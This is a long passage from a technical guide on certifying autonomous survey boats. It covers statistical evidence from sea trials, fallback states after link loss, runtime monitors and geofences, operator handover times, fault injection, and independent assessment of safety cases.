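The Pacific 24 was one of the first boats its certifiers had certified to Degree 3, and the process showed that nobody had fully explored the acceptable ways to comply. Certifiers have since gained more experience with remotely controlled boats. *The UK Naval Authority Glidepath to Certified IMO Degree 4 Autonomy* (Bain, 2025) reports more than 50 Degree 3 certificates but gives no comparable count for Degree 4. Bain is deputy head of the authority that issued the certificates, so this is the regulator's own account.

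Bain explains the caution by saying that regulation exists to protect the public from uncontrolled risk. Activities that affect other people or their property usually get the most attention. If an uncrewed boat hits a yacht, only the people on the yacht can be hurt, and they did not agree to take part in an experiment. For now, the authority assumes that any vessel that endangers other mariners must comply with the COLREGs and have a competent coxswain overseeing it.

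Other standards can be relaxed when nobody is on board. Bain mentions lighter structures and, to reduce the risk of fire, a low-oxygen atmosphere, which no crewed boat could use. The complaint that uncrewed boats face stricter standards is therefore only partly right. Certifiers do ask for more evidence about navigation, but on a crewed boat a qualified person provides part of that evidence. Certifiers can also ask for less where a rule protects only the crew.

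Bain describes three routes towards Degree 4. In the first, the vessel runs autonomously either with no third party within 3 nautical miles or after its owner has shown how it performs against a predicted time and distance of closest approach. If either condition fails, a person must be able to take direct control. A 10-knot boat and a 25-knot vessel 3 nautical miles apart would take about five minutes to meet, which is ample time for an operator who responds in one minute.

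The second route permits autonomy among other traffic if the applicant can demonstrate that the vessel detects uncharted objects at an adequate range, calculates their closest point of approach, or both. The vessel must detect them at least as far away as a person at its main steering position could. The acceptable closest point of approach depends on weather, traffic density, the vessels' characteristics, speeds and relative headings, and nearby hazards. Bain gives no formula for combining these factors, so the applicant has to propose and defend a distance.

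On the third route, an independent organisation assesses how the vessel applies the COLREGs in a simulated environment. This route allows the greatest freedom, which seems odd because Baker and Balfour think simulation cannot be the final answer. The numbers involved in sea trials partly explain it.

### How much a run without failures establishes

Suppose every encounter has the same probability p of failure and the results are independent. The chance of passing n encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

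p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Encounters without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability | Days of staged trials at 12 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 1 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 2 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 84 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 250 |

The first two rows of the table apply to a recent experiment. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports ten head-on and ten crossing encounters between two vessels, with no collisions and no rule violations. The result is encouraging for a new planner, but it is statistically compatible with a failure in one of every four head-on encounters. Pooling the two types of encounter lowers the upper bound on the failure rate to 13.9%, but only for traffic in which they are equally common.

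Staged trials alone are unlikely to support the claim that the survey boat fails in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters. Time in service might, because at 20 encounters a day the boat would reach 2,995 in 150 days, which is one working year. Showing that fewer than one encounter in a million ends in a collision would take about 3 million encounters, or 1,000 years of work, so evidence for that claim has to come mostly from other parts of the safety case.

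A plan that permits no failures also rejects many good boats. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the claim, the boat still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 encounters. A plan that permits one failure needs about 4,740 encounters, but the same boat would then pass 92% of the time. The owner has to choose between these plans in advance, because extending a trial in response to a failure gives the boat an extra chance to pass that the calculation does not include.

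### Encounters that are not independent

Fifty encounters with the same trial boat on one calm afternoon are much weaker evidence than fifty spread over a season, because if the detector can detect that boat's hull in that light, it will probably do so every time.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model with two probabilities: x, that any given run fails, and λ, that a run fails when the one before it did. The correlation between neighbouring runs is

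(λ − x) / (1 − x),

which is zero when λ equals x. For the survey boat's claim, x is 0.001. If λ is 0.5, failures come in bursts of two on average, so bursts start half as often as single failures would. The boat is then more likely to get through a long trial without one, and the owner needs about 5,980 clean encounters instead of 2,995. If λ is 0.9, the number is about 29,900.

Salako and Zhao also give an example in which an assessor is 75% confident before testing that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to support the weaker claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor has any suspicion that the test results are positively correlated, confidence in that claim rises at first as tests pass without a failure, but eventually falls. Even a very good system should fail sooner or later, so a very long run without failures makes it more plausible that the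 tests are too easy or that the people scoring them are missing failures.

If the system might be completely free of faults, confidence does not fall, but it still has a ceiling. For example, with 70% prior confidence that there are no faults and a 10% suspicion of positive correlation, confidence can never exceed about 87.5%. The owner of a survey boat with a learned detector cannot reasonably claim that the boat is free of faults, so the fall in confidence is more relevant to them.

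To address the suspicion, the owner can change the trial boat, the time of day and the sea area, and ask a second team to score the tracks independently. Repeating the same encounters won't remove it, but adding deliberately difficult ones also helps. In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, confidence is higher in a system that has failed a few times than in one that has never failed.

### Fair-weather results

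The formula also assumes that the boat meets the same mix of conditions in trials as in service. Trial teams have good reasons to prefer calm days, since there are people on board and rough weather damages equipment. Suppose the survey boat fails in 1 in 10,000 encounters in calm water and 1 in 100 in waves above a metre, and it meets such waves on a fifth of its working days. Its overall failure rate is about 1 in 480, twice what the owner claims, yet it has a 74% chance of completing 2,995 calm-water encounters without a failure.

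As with simulated encounters, the owner can sample or weight the conditions to match those in service, or narrow the claim. The fixed encounters in the trial plan are worth running because they check specific requirements and provide measured tracks for validating the simulator. Their pass rate does not estimate the failure rate in service, because they are not a random sample.

### Using what the owner already knew

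A classical confidence level describes the test, not the probability that this boat's failure rate is acceptably low. Bayesian methods give that probability, but they need a starting belief about how likely each possible failure rate is. People often choose one for mathematical convenience, and if the data contain no failures, that choice can determine the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply to cars, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The method then uses the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement. After n encounters without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is at most p is at least

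(1 − ε)ⁿθ / [(1 − ε)ⁿθ + (1 − p)ⁿ(1 − θ)].

In this worst case, the boat's failure rate either just meets its goal or just misses the claim. Any other pair of failure rates would be easier to tell apart.

For the survey boat, p is 1 in 1,000 and the goal ε might be 1 in 10,000. If the assessor's prior confidence θ that the boat meets the goal is 90%, 830 clean encounters are enough for 95% confidence in the claim. If θ is 50%, 3,270 are needed, and if it is 10%, 5,710. The method needs fewer encounters than the classical 2,995 only if θ is above about 56%.

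Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. A classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show that a car is as safe as the average human driver. Their method requires 69 million miles when θ is 90% and 476 million when θ is 10%, with the goal set at 100 times safer than human drivers.

The result therefore depends on where θ comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, the record of similar systems, or a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. On the survey boat, that subsystem might be a separate radar function that stops the boat, although stopping does not always keep it 500 m from a moving vessel. The method removes unjustified detail from the starting belief but does not correct an optimistic θ. An owner who wants to sell the boat should therefore not choose θ alone, and the same trials must not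 count towards both θ and n.

Even with a well-supported θ, no amount of testing justifies a claim stricter than ε, and this version of the method assumes independent encounters and a constant failure rate. Failures also sharply increase the amount of testing it requires. For a claim of about 4 deaths per billion miles, one fatality raises the requirement to 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely.

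### When the software changes during the trials

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only if it uses the same version of the software. Developers usually want to fix the problems that trials reveal, so on a strict reading they would have to start accumulating test evidence again after each fix.

Zhao and colleagues offer a way to count part of the old version's record toward the new one. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the survey boat has completed 830 clean encounters, with θ at 90%, when its owner updates the planner. If φ is 100%, the boat needs no further clean encounters. At 99% it needs about 240, and at 80% about 2,190, far more than the original 830.

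The last figure arises because the assessor has direct grounds for confidence in the old version but knows the new one only by comparison, so the result can look absurd even though an 80% chance that the new version is no worse seems like good news. If the owner can justify the original θ for the new version as well, it may be quicker to start again. Either way, weekly releases make it almost impossible to accumulate a large count of encounters, so the owner should freeze the software before the main trial.

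### What an operating record has to contain

Owners often summarise experience in miles or as a percentage of time under autonomous control. Baker and Balfour cite a large uncrewed vessel in the US Navy's Ghost Fleet Overlord programme, which completed 98% of a 4,421-nautical-mile voyage at the highest level of autonomy, with six crew members on board. If the percentage refers to distance, people controlled the vessel for about 88 nautical miles. Those could have been the easiest miles of the voyage or the approaches to harbour, where most of the traffic is.

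Distance travelled is weak evidence about collision avoidance because a vessel on empty ocean has nothing to avoid. Two vessels could each cover 1,000 miles without a failure, one meeting 3 other vessels and the other 400. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate per encounter would be 63% for the first and 0.75% for the second.

Interventions are informative, but their rate is a poor measure of safety. Zhao and colleagues explain why using road tests, where the rules require a report each time a human driver takes over from the software. Some drivers take over because they are nervous or uncomfortable, and others miss a danger that passes without consequence. Drivers also tend to trust the software more and pay less attention as it improves, so takeovers can become rarer partly because the supervision is worse. Baker and Balfour raise a similar concern about crews who supervise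 instead of steering, and cite research linking this role to complacency and loss of practice.

A downward trend in takeovers does not prove that the current version is safe. A single update can make the software much worse, and a forecast based on earlier versions will not reflect this until failures appear. Zhao and colleagues consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough.

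The level of detail in the record also matters. Salako and Muhammad study software that either allows a vehicle's planned action or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing something dangerous. If the log records only that a failure happened, the assessor has to guess which kind it was. For the survey boat, ten needless turns and ten failures to respond to a ferry would both appear as "ten failures". Salako and Muhammad find that even apparently cautious ways of using such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

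Salako and Muhammad would ideally log every decision with the software version, the conditions and the input data, so that someone can later determine what the right decision was. This is hardest to determine after an intervention. If an operator stops the survey boat and no collision follows, the stop may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the stop, and the result depends on how they model the other vessel.

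The survey boat's log should also state who was commanding the boat, when each encounter began and ended, how close the hulls came, and which vessel moved out of the way. If a ferry makes a wide detour around the boat, the encounter counts as a pass but shows almost nothing about the boat's planner. A log that relies on the boat's own sensors has a worse gap, because it omits every vessel those sensors missed. The owner therefore needs an independent source, such as a shore radar or an observer, for at least a sample of days.

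### Whether other mariners can read the boat

Other mariners have to predict what the survey boat will do from what they can see of it, so the COLREGs call for any change of course or speed made to avoid a collision to be readily apparent by eye or on radar. At 10 knots, a 30-degree turn moves the boat about 154 m sideways in a minute, while a 5-degree turn moves it only 27 m, which is easy to miss on a radar screen. At night, an officer directly ahead sees both the boat's red and green sidelights, and a large turn to starboard hides the green one.

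Trials between two autonomous vessels do not test whether a human skipper would find them predictable. In a head-on encounter from *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways*, each vessel planned half of the avoiding manoeuvre and predicted that the other would do the rest. The prediction was good because both vessels were running the same planner. A human skipper might see half a manoeuvre as hesitation and wait, or turn the other way.

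The owner claims that watchkeepers name the correct passing side in 95% of encounters. Showing this at 95% confidence requires 59 correct answers out of 59, or 92 out of 93. The answers should come from many people, because 59 from one experienced ferry captain are mainly evidence about that captain. The group should also include yacht skippers and fishermen, who may have less training and no radar. It should exclude anyone who has seen the boat's planner at work before, because they may have learned how it usually behaves.

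A simulator cannot fully reproduce how people behave towards a real boat with nobody on it. During the supervised stage, the owner could compare how early other vessels give way to the boat when it runs autonomously and when a crew steers it along the same route. If other vessels give way much later to the autonomous boat, or make more sudden turns near it, their crews are probably having trouble predicting what it will do.

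Signals might help, and the COLREGs already provide some, such as one short blast on the whistle for a turn to starboard and two for a turn to port. The lights for a vessel "not under command" would be misleading on an autonomous boat that is working normally because, despite the wording, they mean that exceptional circumstances prevent the vessel from manoeuvring as the rules require.

An autonomous boat could show a special light, or include a code in its radio broadcast, to indicate that it is running autonomously. Other mariners would then know that nobody may answer the radio, but not which way the boat is about to turn. Some might give it more room, while others might cut across its bow because they expect it to stop. The signal would also have to change whenever the boat's operating mode changes, including when the data link drops.

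Broadcasting the planned track would give more useful information to mariners with equipment to display it, but it would not help a kayaker. The planner would also have to keep its plan stable, because one that recalculates ten times a second could broadcast a port turn and a starboard turn within the same minute. The owner can test either kind of signal by showing the same encounters to two groups of watchkeepers, only one of which sees the signal, and comparing how often each group predicts the boat's course correctly.

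If an autonomous boat carries a flashing light and broadcasts the word "trial" in its name during sea trials, ferries may stay a mile away, and the encounters will be easier than those it meets later without these signals. Trials in ordinary traffic should therefore use the same lights, markings and broadcasts that the boat will have in service.

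## Evidence for fallback when the link is lost or limits are exceeded

The survey boat would have to work for about 1,000 years to show from its record alone that fewer than one encounter in a million ends in a collision. A fallback can make it possible to support such a claim with far fewer trials. If the main autonomy needs the fallback in at most 1 encounter in 1,000, the fallback fails at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and the two kinds of failure are unrelated, then both fail together in at most 1 encounter in a million. (The boat's figures are illustrative, as before.) Showing each of the two failure rates at 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Engineers can run most of the fallback trials on a test bench, which takes about six days at three minutes per trial.

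This is possible because a fallback can be simple. A timer that counts the seconds since the last message from shore has only one input, whereas the boat's cameras might record more scenes than anyone could list.

Costello and Xu explain that on a US Navy ship, the captain's standing orders begin with an instruction for the officer of the deck to alert the captain whenever there is a question about what to do. An autonomous vessel that has lost its link has nobody to ask, so its owner has to choose its fallback in advance.

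### From detection to recovery

The survey boat and the remote operations centre send each other a time-stamped message every second. If either end receives nothing for eight seconds, it declares the link lost. A shorter limit would cause false alarms. If one message in ten goes missing at random, a three-second limit trips about three times an hour, while an eight-second limit almost never does. Real dropouts tend to come in bursts, for example when a steep wave blocks the antenna, so the owner should set the limit from recorded dropouts.

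The link can also fail in only one direction, so each message has to confirm that the sender is still receiving messages from the other end. The time stamps reveal when a link still works but delivers camera images 20 seconds late.

After that, the boat follows a fixed timetable:

1. At 8 seconds, it switches to unsupervised running, and alarms sound at both ends.
2. For the next 60 seconds, it continues along its route, because nothing is wrong with its navigation.
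3. At 68 seconds, it enters its fallback state. If it is in the middle of avoiding another vessel, it finishes doing so first.
4. It resumes normal work only when the link has held for a full minute and the operator has confirmed.

The second step is acceptable only where the safety case covers unsupervised operation. The fourth step keeps an unreliable link from stopping and starting the boat every few minutes, which would confuse everyone nearby. The boat must also discard old orders when the link returns, since an order to speed up may no longer be safe a minute later.

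The IMO expects a ship to be able to notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state and while it remains in one. After a link failure, the ship needs a second route for that notice, such as a satellite connection. If the second route fails too, the operator can work out roughly what the boat is doing from the timetable, which is a good reason to keep the timetable fixed.

Other faults need different timing. If the radar fails, the boat should immediately slow down and alert the operator, because waiting 60 seconds would mean running at full speed without radar.

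### Where each fallback state is dangerous

The table compares five fallback states for the survey boat.

| Fallback state | What must still work | Where it is suitable | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the engine | Almost nothing | Open water with little traffic | In a traffic lane; upwind of rocks or a wind farm |
| Hold position | Engine, steering, positioning | Near an obstacle, in quiet water | In a traffic lane; with a false satellite position, which the boat would try to correct by moving |
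| Slow down | Engine, steering, most sensors | In worsening visibility, or after one sensor fails | In a strong current; when the COLREGs require the boat to keep its speed |
| Return along the track | All of these, and collision avoidance | Just after entering fog | When the turn crosses another vessel's bow |
| Continue to a refuge | Nearly everything | After a long link failure with navigation intact | When the fault is in the planner or the sensors |

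The fallbacks that need the least equipment also rely most on other vessels to keep clear. Suppose the boat loses its link halfway across a traffic lane 2 nautical miles wide. At 10 knots it could leave the lane in six minutes, but instead it stops and waits three hours for a tow. If a ship 30 m wide passes every ten minutes, 18 ships pass before the tow arrives. If they are spread evenly across the lane and none of them reacts, there is about a 1 in 5 chance that at least one hits the boat. Most crews would see the boat and turn, but a 12 m boat low in the water is easy to miss in fog.

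The owner needs more than one fallback state and a rule for choosing between them. For example, the boat might stop if it is on a survey line but keep going if it is crossing a shipping lane. Applying that rule requires the boat's position, so even the simplest fallback then depends on the positioning receiver.

Slowing down is a borderline case of fallback, because the boat may still be inside its operational envelope. But one clause of the MASS Code uses "fallback state" for running at reduced performance, so the owner should state whether the term includes slowing down.

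Which lights the vessel shows in fallback should also be decided in advance. "Not under command" lights are right for a vessel with a dead engine, but not for one that has stopped only because its link failed.

### Two accidents in California

In July 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. Officials were rushing to fix a software glitch when another boat struck the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos and reported the collision the following month. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies built the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat appeared to continue on its course afterwards.

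On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat accelerated past it and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a preliminary Navy investigation indicated that the towed boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

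The causes remain uncertain. The Navy did not tell DefenseScoop whether a person or a technical malfunction produced the command. The Maritime Executive attributes it to a person, but the Navy's statement does not confirm this. Reuters cites one unnamed source with direct knowledge, who blamed both accidents on a mix of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment to Reuters.

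Some precautions make sense whatever the causes were. When several uncrewed boats work together, a stop on one should also stop or divert those nearby, because a stopped boat depends on the others to avoid it. The signal to the other boats should not pass through the software that may have failed. On a boat under tow, turning the engine off is safe only if it stays off. A hand-operated switch that lets the towing crew physically disconnect the engine controls would protect them from a mistaken order as well as a software fault.

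### Monitors, geofences and a simpler controller

A runtime monitor checks the vessel's state during operation and imposes a limit or triggers a fallback. The survey boat's monitor runs on its own small computer. Ten times a second, it checks the boat's speed, the age of the latest radar picture and the distance to the edge of the permitted area, among other things.

That edge is a geofence, a boundary stored as a line on a chart. The monitor has to act before the boat reaches it, at a distance of at least

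speed × reaction time + stopping distance + position error.

At 10 knots, a boat that takes 3 seconds to react and 80 m to stop, with a position error of 5 m, needs a margin of about 100 m. At 5 knots it needs only about 33 m, because halving the speed cuts the stopping distance to roughly a quarter. Neither figure allows for drift after the boat has stopped. A 1-knot current would carry it over the line almost immediately, so the boat must hold its position or the owner must add more room. Another 300 m would allow about ten minutes of drift in that current.

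The monitor can also switch control from the main planner to a simpler controller, an arrangement engineers often call a simplex architecture. Engineers first work out the safe states, meaning every combination of position, speed and heading from which the simpler controller can keep the boat within its limits. The monitor passes on the planner's next order only if every state that order could lead to before the next check is safe. Otherwise, the simpler controller takes over.

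The boat starts in S, and each order that the monitor allows keeps it there. If the monitor blocks an order, the boat is still in a state the simple controller can handle. The boat therefore stays within its limits whatever the planner orders, even if the planner contains a learned component that nobody can fully analyse. Only the monitor, the simple controller and the calculation of S have to be verified. All three can be small enough for mathematical proof, which Costello and Xu value because it gives certifiers insight into what a system will *not* do.

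This argument is strong for a fixed boundary but weaker for moving vessels, because S then depends on what the other vessel does and on the sensors detecting it. The boat is also slow, so to guarantee a 500 m pass, the simple controller would have to be on its escape course while a 25-knot vessel was still 1,250 m away. The monitor would then interrupt many encounters that the planner was about to resolve. To guarantee 100 m, the controller would have to be on that course only by the time the vessel was 250 m away. With 18 seconds allowed for reacting and turning, the monitor could wait until a vessel on a collision course was about 575 m away. The fallback can therefore support a separate claim about collisions, but it gives little support to the 500 m claim.

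### When the argument holds

The one-in-a-million figure depends on the main autonomy and the fallback failing for unrelated reasons. If 5% of the main autonomy's failures come from something that also disables the fallback, such as a loss of power, both will fail in about 1 in 20,000 encounters. Giving the fallback its own batteries, computer and way of sensing trouble would lower that rate much more than further testing of the fallback, which would hardly change it. The owner should also check for less obvious connections, such as a shared clock or a software update that installs the same faulty library on both computers.

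The monitor must also detect trouble early enough for the boat to switch to the fallback and complete it before breaking a limit. This must hold even in the worst permitted conditions, such as a heavy load and a following sea.

The boat must also be able to reach a suitable fallback state from every state in which it is allowed to operate. The owner can check this with a grid that lists permitted situations down one side and failures along the top, with at least one workable fallback in each cell. An empty cell is a gap in the case. If the engine fails in the traffic lane, for example, the boat can neither continue nor hold its position, leaving only a contingency plan such as calling a tug. To avoid relying on that, the owner could fit a second engine with its own fuel supply or remove the lane from the area where the boat may run unsupervised.

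### Working out the handover time

Handing control to a person is often the preferred response, but it works only if there is enough time. Suppose worsening visibility will take the boat outside its limits in 90 seconds, and slowing down and turning back takes 40 seconds. The operator needs 60 seconds to understand the situation, and the link adds 2 seconds in total:

60 + 2 + 40 = 102 seconds.

The operator therefore cannot be relied on to prevent the breach, because the response can come 12 seconds too late, and the boat has to act first. It must begin the manoeuvre at least 40 seconds before the limit, so it can wait no more than 50 seconds after the alert for an order. An operator who takes the full 60 seconds will find it already turning. The display should therefore announce the manoeuvre in advance, and the boat should complete it unless the operator deliberately takes control. Otherwise,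 the operator could order a turn to port when the boat is halfway through a turn to starboard.

The same sum shows a weakness in an earlier claim, that the boat will alert the operator at least 60 seconds before worsening visibility or traffic breaks an assumption. That gives the operator time to understand the problem but no time to act. To leave time for the manoeuvre, the alert has to come at least 102 seconds before the limit. If visibility falls by 0.2 nautical miles a minute, the boat must alert the operator at about 2.34 nautical miles instead of 2.2.

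The owner should also set the handover limit at a time that, say, 95% of operators meet, rather than at an average. If 60 seconds were a typical operator's time, about half of all handovers would take longer. The boat should act alone if the operator exceeds the limit.

### How quickly people take over

The IMO asks for "ample time and sufficient information" for operators but does not specify a time in seconds. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people in a simulator, including navigators and video gamers. Each participant watched for 5 or 30 minutes, then had to handle two critical events with either 20 or 60 seconds available. In one event the automation detected the problem and handed over control, and in the other the participant had to notice it and take over.

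Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, when they had less time, and when they had no decision support system. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. This is only partly reassuring, because half an hour is much shorter than a working shift.

Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), asked 47 master mariners how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation after a junior officer called them. Their answers averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and some were as high as 10 minutes. Experience made almost no difference to the answers. Replacing the 60 seconds in the survey boat's calculation with 2.9 minutes would give a total of 216 seconds, more than twice the time available.

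Those figures were recalled rather than measured and include the walk to the bridge, so they are probably too pessimistic for an operator already at a desk. Wróbel and colleagues cite studies suggesting around 20 seconds or more for somebody already in the control room. For automated road vehicles, *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds. But a driver can look through the windscreen, while a remote operator has to work out what is happening from screens and may first have to identify which vessel needs help.

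The survey's findings on alarms may matter more for a remote operations centre. Of the 37 captains who described their most stressful call, 27 found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms effective and 11 found them ineffective. When an autonomous boat requests help, no officer is there to explain the situation, so the alert has to provide the explanation, for example by giving the limit at risk, the time left, the nearby vessels and what the boat will do if nobody responds.

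The survey boat's owner still has to measure a time for the safety case, because none of this provides one. The tests should use the real displays, the number of boats each operator will supervise, and unannounced alerts late in a shift. Timing should stop when the operator gives a *correct* order, because a fast wrong one is no use. As in the tests with watchkeepers, 59 successes out of 59 would support a 95% claim, provided they involve many operators. The owner should repeat the tests periodically, since Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects operators who seldom intervene to lose their skills and "ship sense".

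### Estimating risk during the voyage

A monitor that checks each limit separately can miss a combination of small problems. In *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, Utne, Rokseth and colleagues propose supervisory risk control, in which the ship's control system estimates the overall risk during the voyage and changes its plans before anything reaches a limit. This belongs in the top layer of the control system, which plans and replans the mission, and is meant to avoid needing the contingency system.

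Such a system needs information on which hazardous events to prevent, what causes them, and which combinations of causes are dangerous. It must also detect which causes are present and work out how each combination changes the risk. Utne and colleagues identify the events and causes with the hazard analysis method STPA, then turn them into a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each node is a condition and each arrow shows an influence. Each node has a table giving the probability of its states for every combination of the conditions that influence it.

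A small network for the survey boat might estimate the chance of confirming a track too late:

| Camera lens | Radar picture | Chance of a late track |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 0.1% |
| Spray | Clear | 0.5% |
| Clear | Cluttered | 1% |
| Spray | Cluttered | 10% |

In calm water, with a clear lens and a 5% chance of radar clutter, the overall risk is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 0.15%. Later the camera detects spray, and the network estimates the chance of clutter at 30% from the wave height. The risk is now 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 3.4%. This is more than twenty times higher, though the waves are still within the permitted height and the camera still passes its self-check. The boat could slow down or warn the operator at this point, long before a single-limit monitor would react.

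The numbers these networks need are hard to find. Utne and colleagues note that risk analysts typically build the networks from subjective knowledge, and they describe their own framework as a first step. A network with dozens of nodes is also much harder to verify than a timer, so using one to trigger the fallback would be unwise. The owner can use it to make the boat more cautious, but a low risk estimate should never delay or cancel a response to a fixed limit.

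### Injecting faults

To show that the fallback works, engineers deliberately cause failures and record what happens. Wherever possible, they should make the real equipment fail. Sending the software a "radar failed" message doesn't test whether it can detect the failure, which is the step most likely to go wrong. Dead equipment is usually easy to detect, but a radar that keeps repeating its last picture is harder because it still appears to be working.

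| Fault | How engineers cause it | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Link lost | Disconnect the antenna | Alarms at both ends within 10 seconds; fallback within 70 |
| Link lost in one direction | Block messages from boat to shore | The same |
| Old order arrives | Hold back an order for 30 seconds, then release it | Boat discards the order and logs it |
| Radar freezes | Repeat the last picture | Boat begins to slow down within 10 seconds |
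| Position drifts | Shift the satellite position by 1 m every second | Boat rejects the position before the error exceeds 50 m |
| Planner hangs | Halt its program during a turn | Simple controller takes over within 3 seconds |
| Power dips | Cut the main supply for 2 seconds | Simple controller keeps running; a stopped engine stays off |

Writing out the tests can reveal conflicts in the case. The owner claimed that the boat begins the listed response within 10 seconds of any single failure. After 10 seconds, a drifting position is only 10 m wrong, which the boat may not be able to tell from ordinary error, so this fault needs a limit in metres instead of seconds. The geofence's 100 m margin also allowed for a position error of only 5 m. If the boat may not notice a drift until the error reaches 50 m, the margin has to grow to about 145 m.

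The timing of each fault matters as much as its type, so engineers should inject faults during a turn, during a handover and just before the boat reaches a geofence. Testing seven faults in eight situations, ten times each at slightly different moments, takes 560 runs, or 28 hours on a bench. The team can then repeat about two dozen of these runs at sea to check that the bench results apply to the boat. To support the claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands, the 2,995 runs also need a realistic mix of faults, because disconnecting an antenna thousands of times doesn't test how the boat responds to a frozen radar.

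Failures may also happen at the same time. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) examines a simulated sequence on an uncrewed river ferry that combines a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and loss of the link to shore. The survey boat carries no passengers, but its owner could test combined failures too, such as losing the link while the boat is already running slowly because its radar has failed.

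A fallback can also break without anyone noticing, because the boat seldom uses it. If the relay that stops the engine fails once in 1,000 days on average, and the crew ashore test it every 30 days, it will be broken about 1.5% of the time, which alone is 15 times the permitted failure rate. Daily testing reduces this to 0.05%, so the claim depends on a short check before each departure.

For each test, the record should give the software version, the sea state, the traffic and the exact moment of the fault, timed by a clock that the fault cannot affect. It should also show when the boat detected the fault, when each alarm sounded, which fallback the boat selected, where it went and how it recovered. The IMO expects a ship's logs to allow a complete reconstruction of its operations, including automated decisions, and to be kept for at least 30 days. That may be long enough for an accident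 investigation that starts promptly, but evidence for a safety case has to be kept for as long as the case relies on it.

The owner should also log every fallback in service, including the needless ones. A vessel that stops three times a day because of false alarms may pass every test in the table, but a ferry captain who meets it regularly could reasonably call it unpredictable.

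## Assessing the case and keeping it valid after changes

The people who wrote the survey boat's safety case want it to succeed, so an independent assessor has to decide whether to believe it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain that assessors review the developers' work instead of repeating it, although they may commission analyses of their own. (The boat's figures are still illustrative.)

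### An order of reading

An assessor can work faster by checking the top claim and its limits before reading the test reports. Starting with the reports can mean spending weeks on good results that support the wrong claim. The survey boat's claim includes a distance, a failure rate, a confidence level and a list of assumptions. The assessor compares those assumptions with the concept of operations. If the owner plans to work through the winter but the case assumes 2 nautical miles of visibility, the case also has to show what the boat does in fog.

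The next step is to check the reasoning. Whenever the owner divides a claim, the parts must cover all of it. Bloomfield and Rushby have the case's author state this as a separate "side-claim", which needs its own support. The survey boat's owner divided collision avoidance into head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters. A ship at anchor fits none of these, so the boat could pass 100 m from one without contradicting any branch of the argument. For arguments drawn in GSN, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) includes a step-by-step review process.

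The assessor then checks that each item of evidence applies to this software version and this envelope, and separates measurements from the owner's conclusions. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with American warplanes in the Second World War. Planes that returned had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The fuselage therefore seemed to need armour, but the count left out planes that did not return, and the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes. The survey boat's log has the same gap, because it omits the vessels its sensors missed.

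Relevant evidence can still carry little weight. One measure, which came out of wartime codebreaking, compares how likely the evidence E is if the claim C is true with how likely it is if C is false:

weight = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

Suppose the boat fails in either 1 in 1,000 encounters, as claimed, or 1 in 100. The probability of 12 clean encounters is 99% at the claimed rate and 89% at the higher rate. The ratio is 1.11, and the weight, which is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, is only 0.05. For 300 clean encounters, the probabilities are 74% and 5%, which gives a weight of 1.2.

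Finally, the assessor asks what would make the claim false.

### Three defeaters

The central aim of Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to safety cases, is an "indefeasible" case, meaning one whose authors have examined every credible doubt and are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for a systematic search for defeaters and a record of the results.

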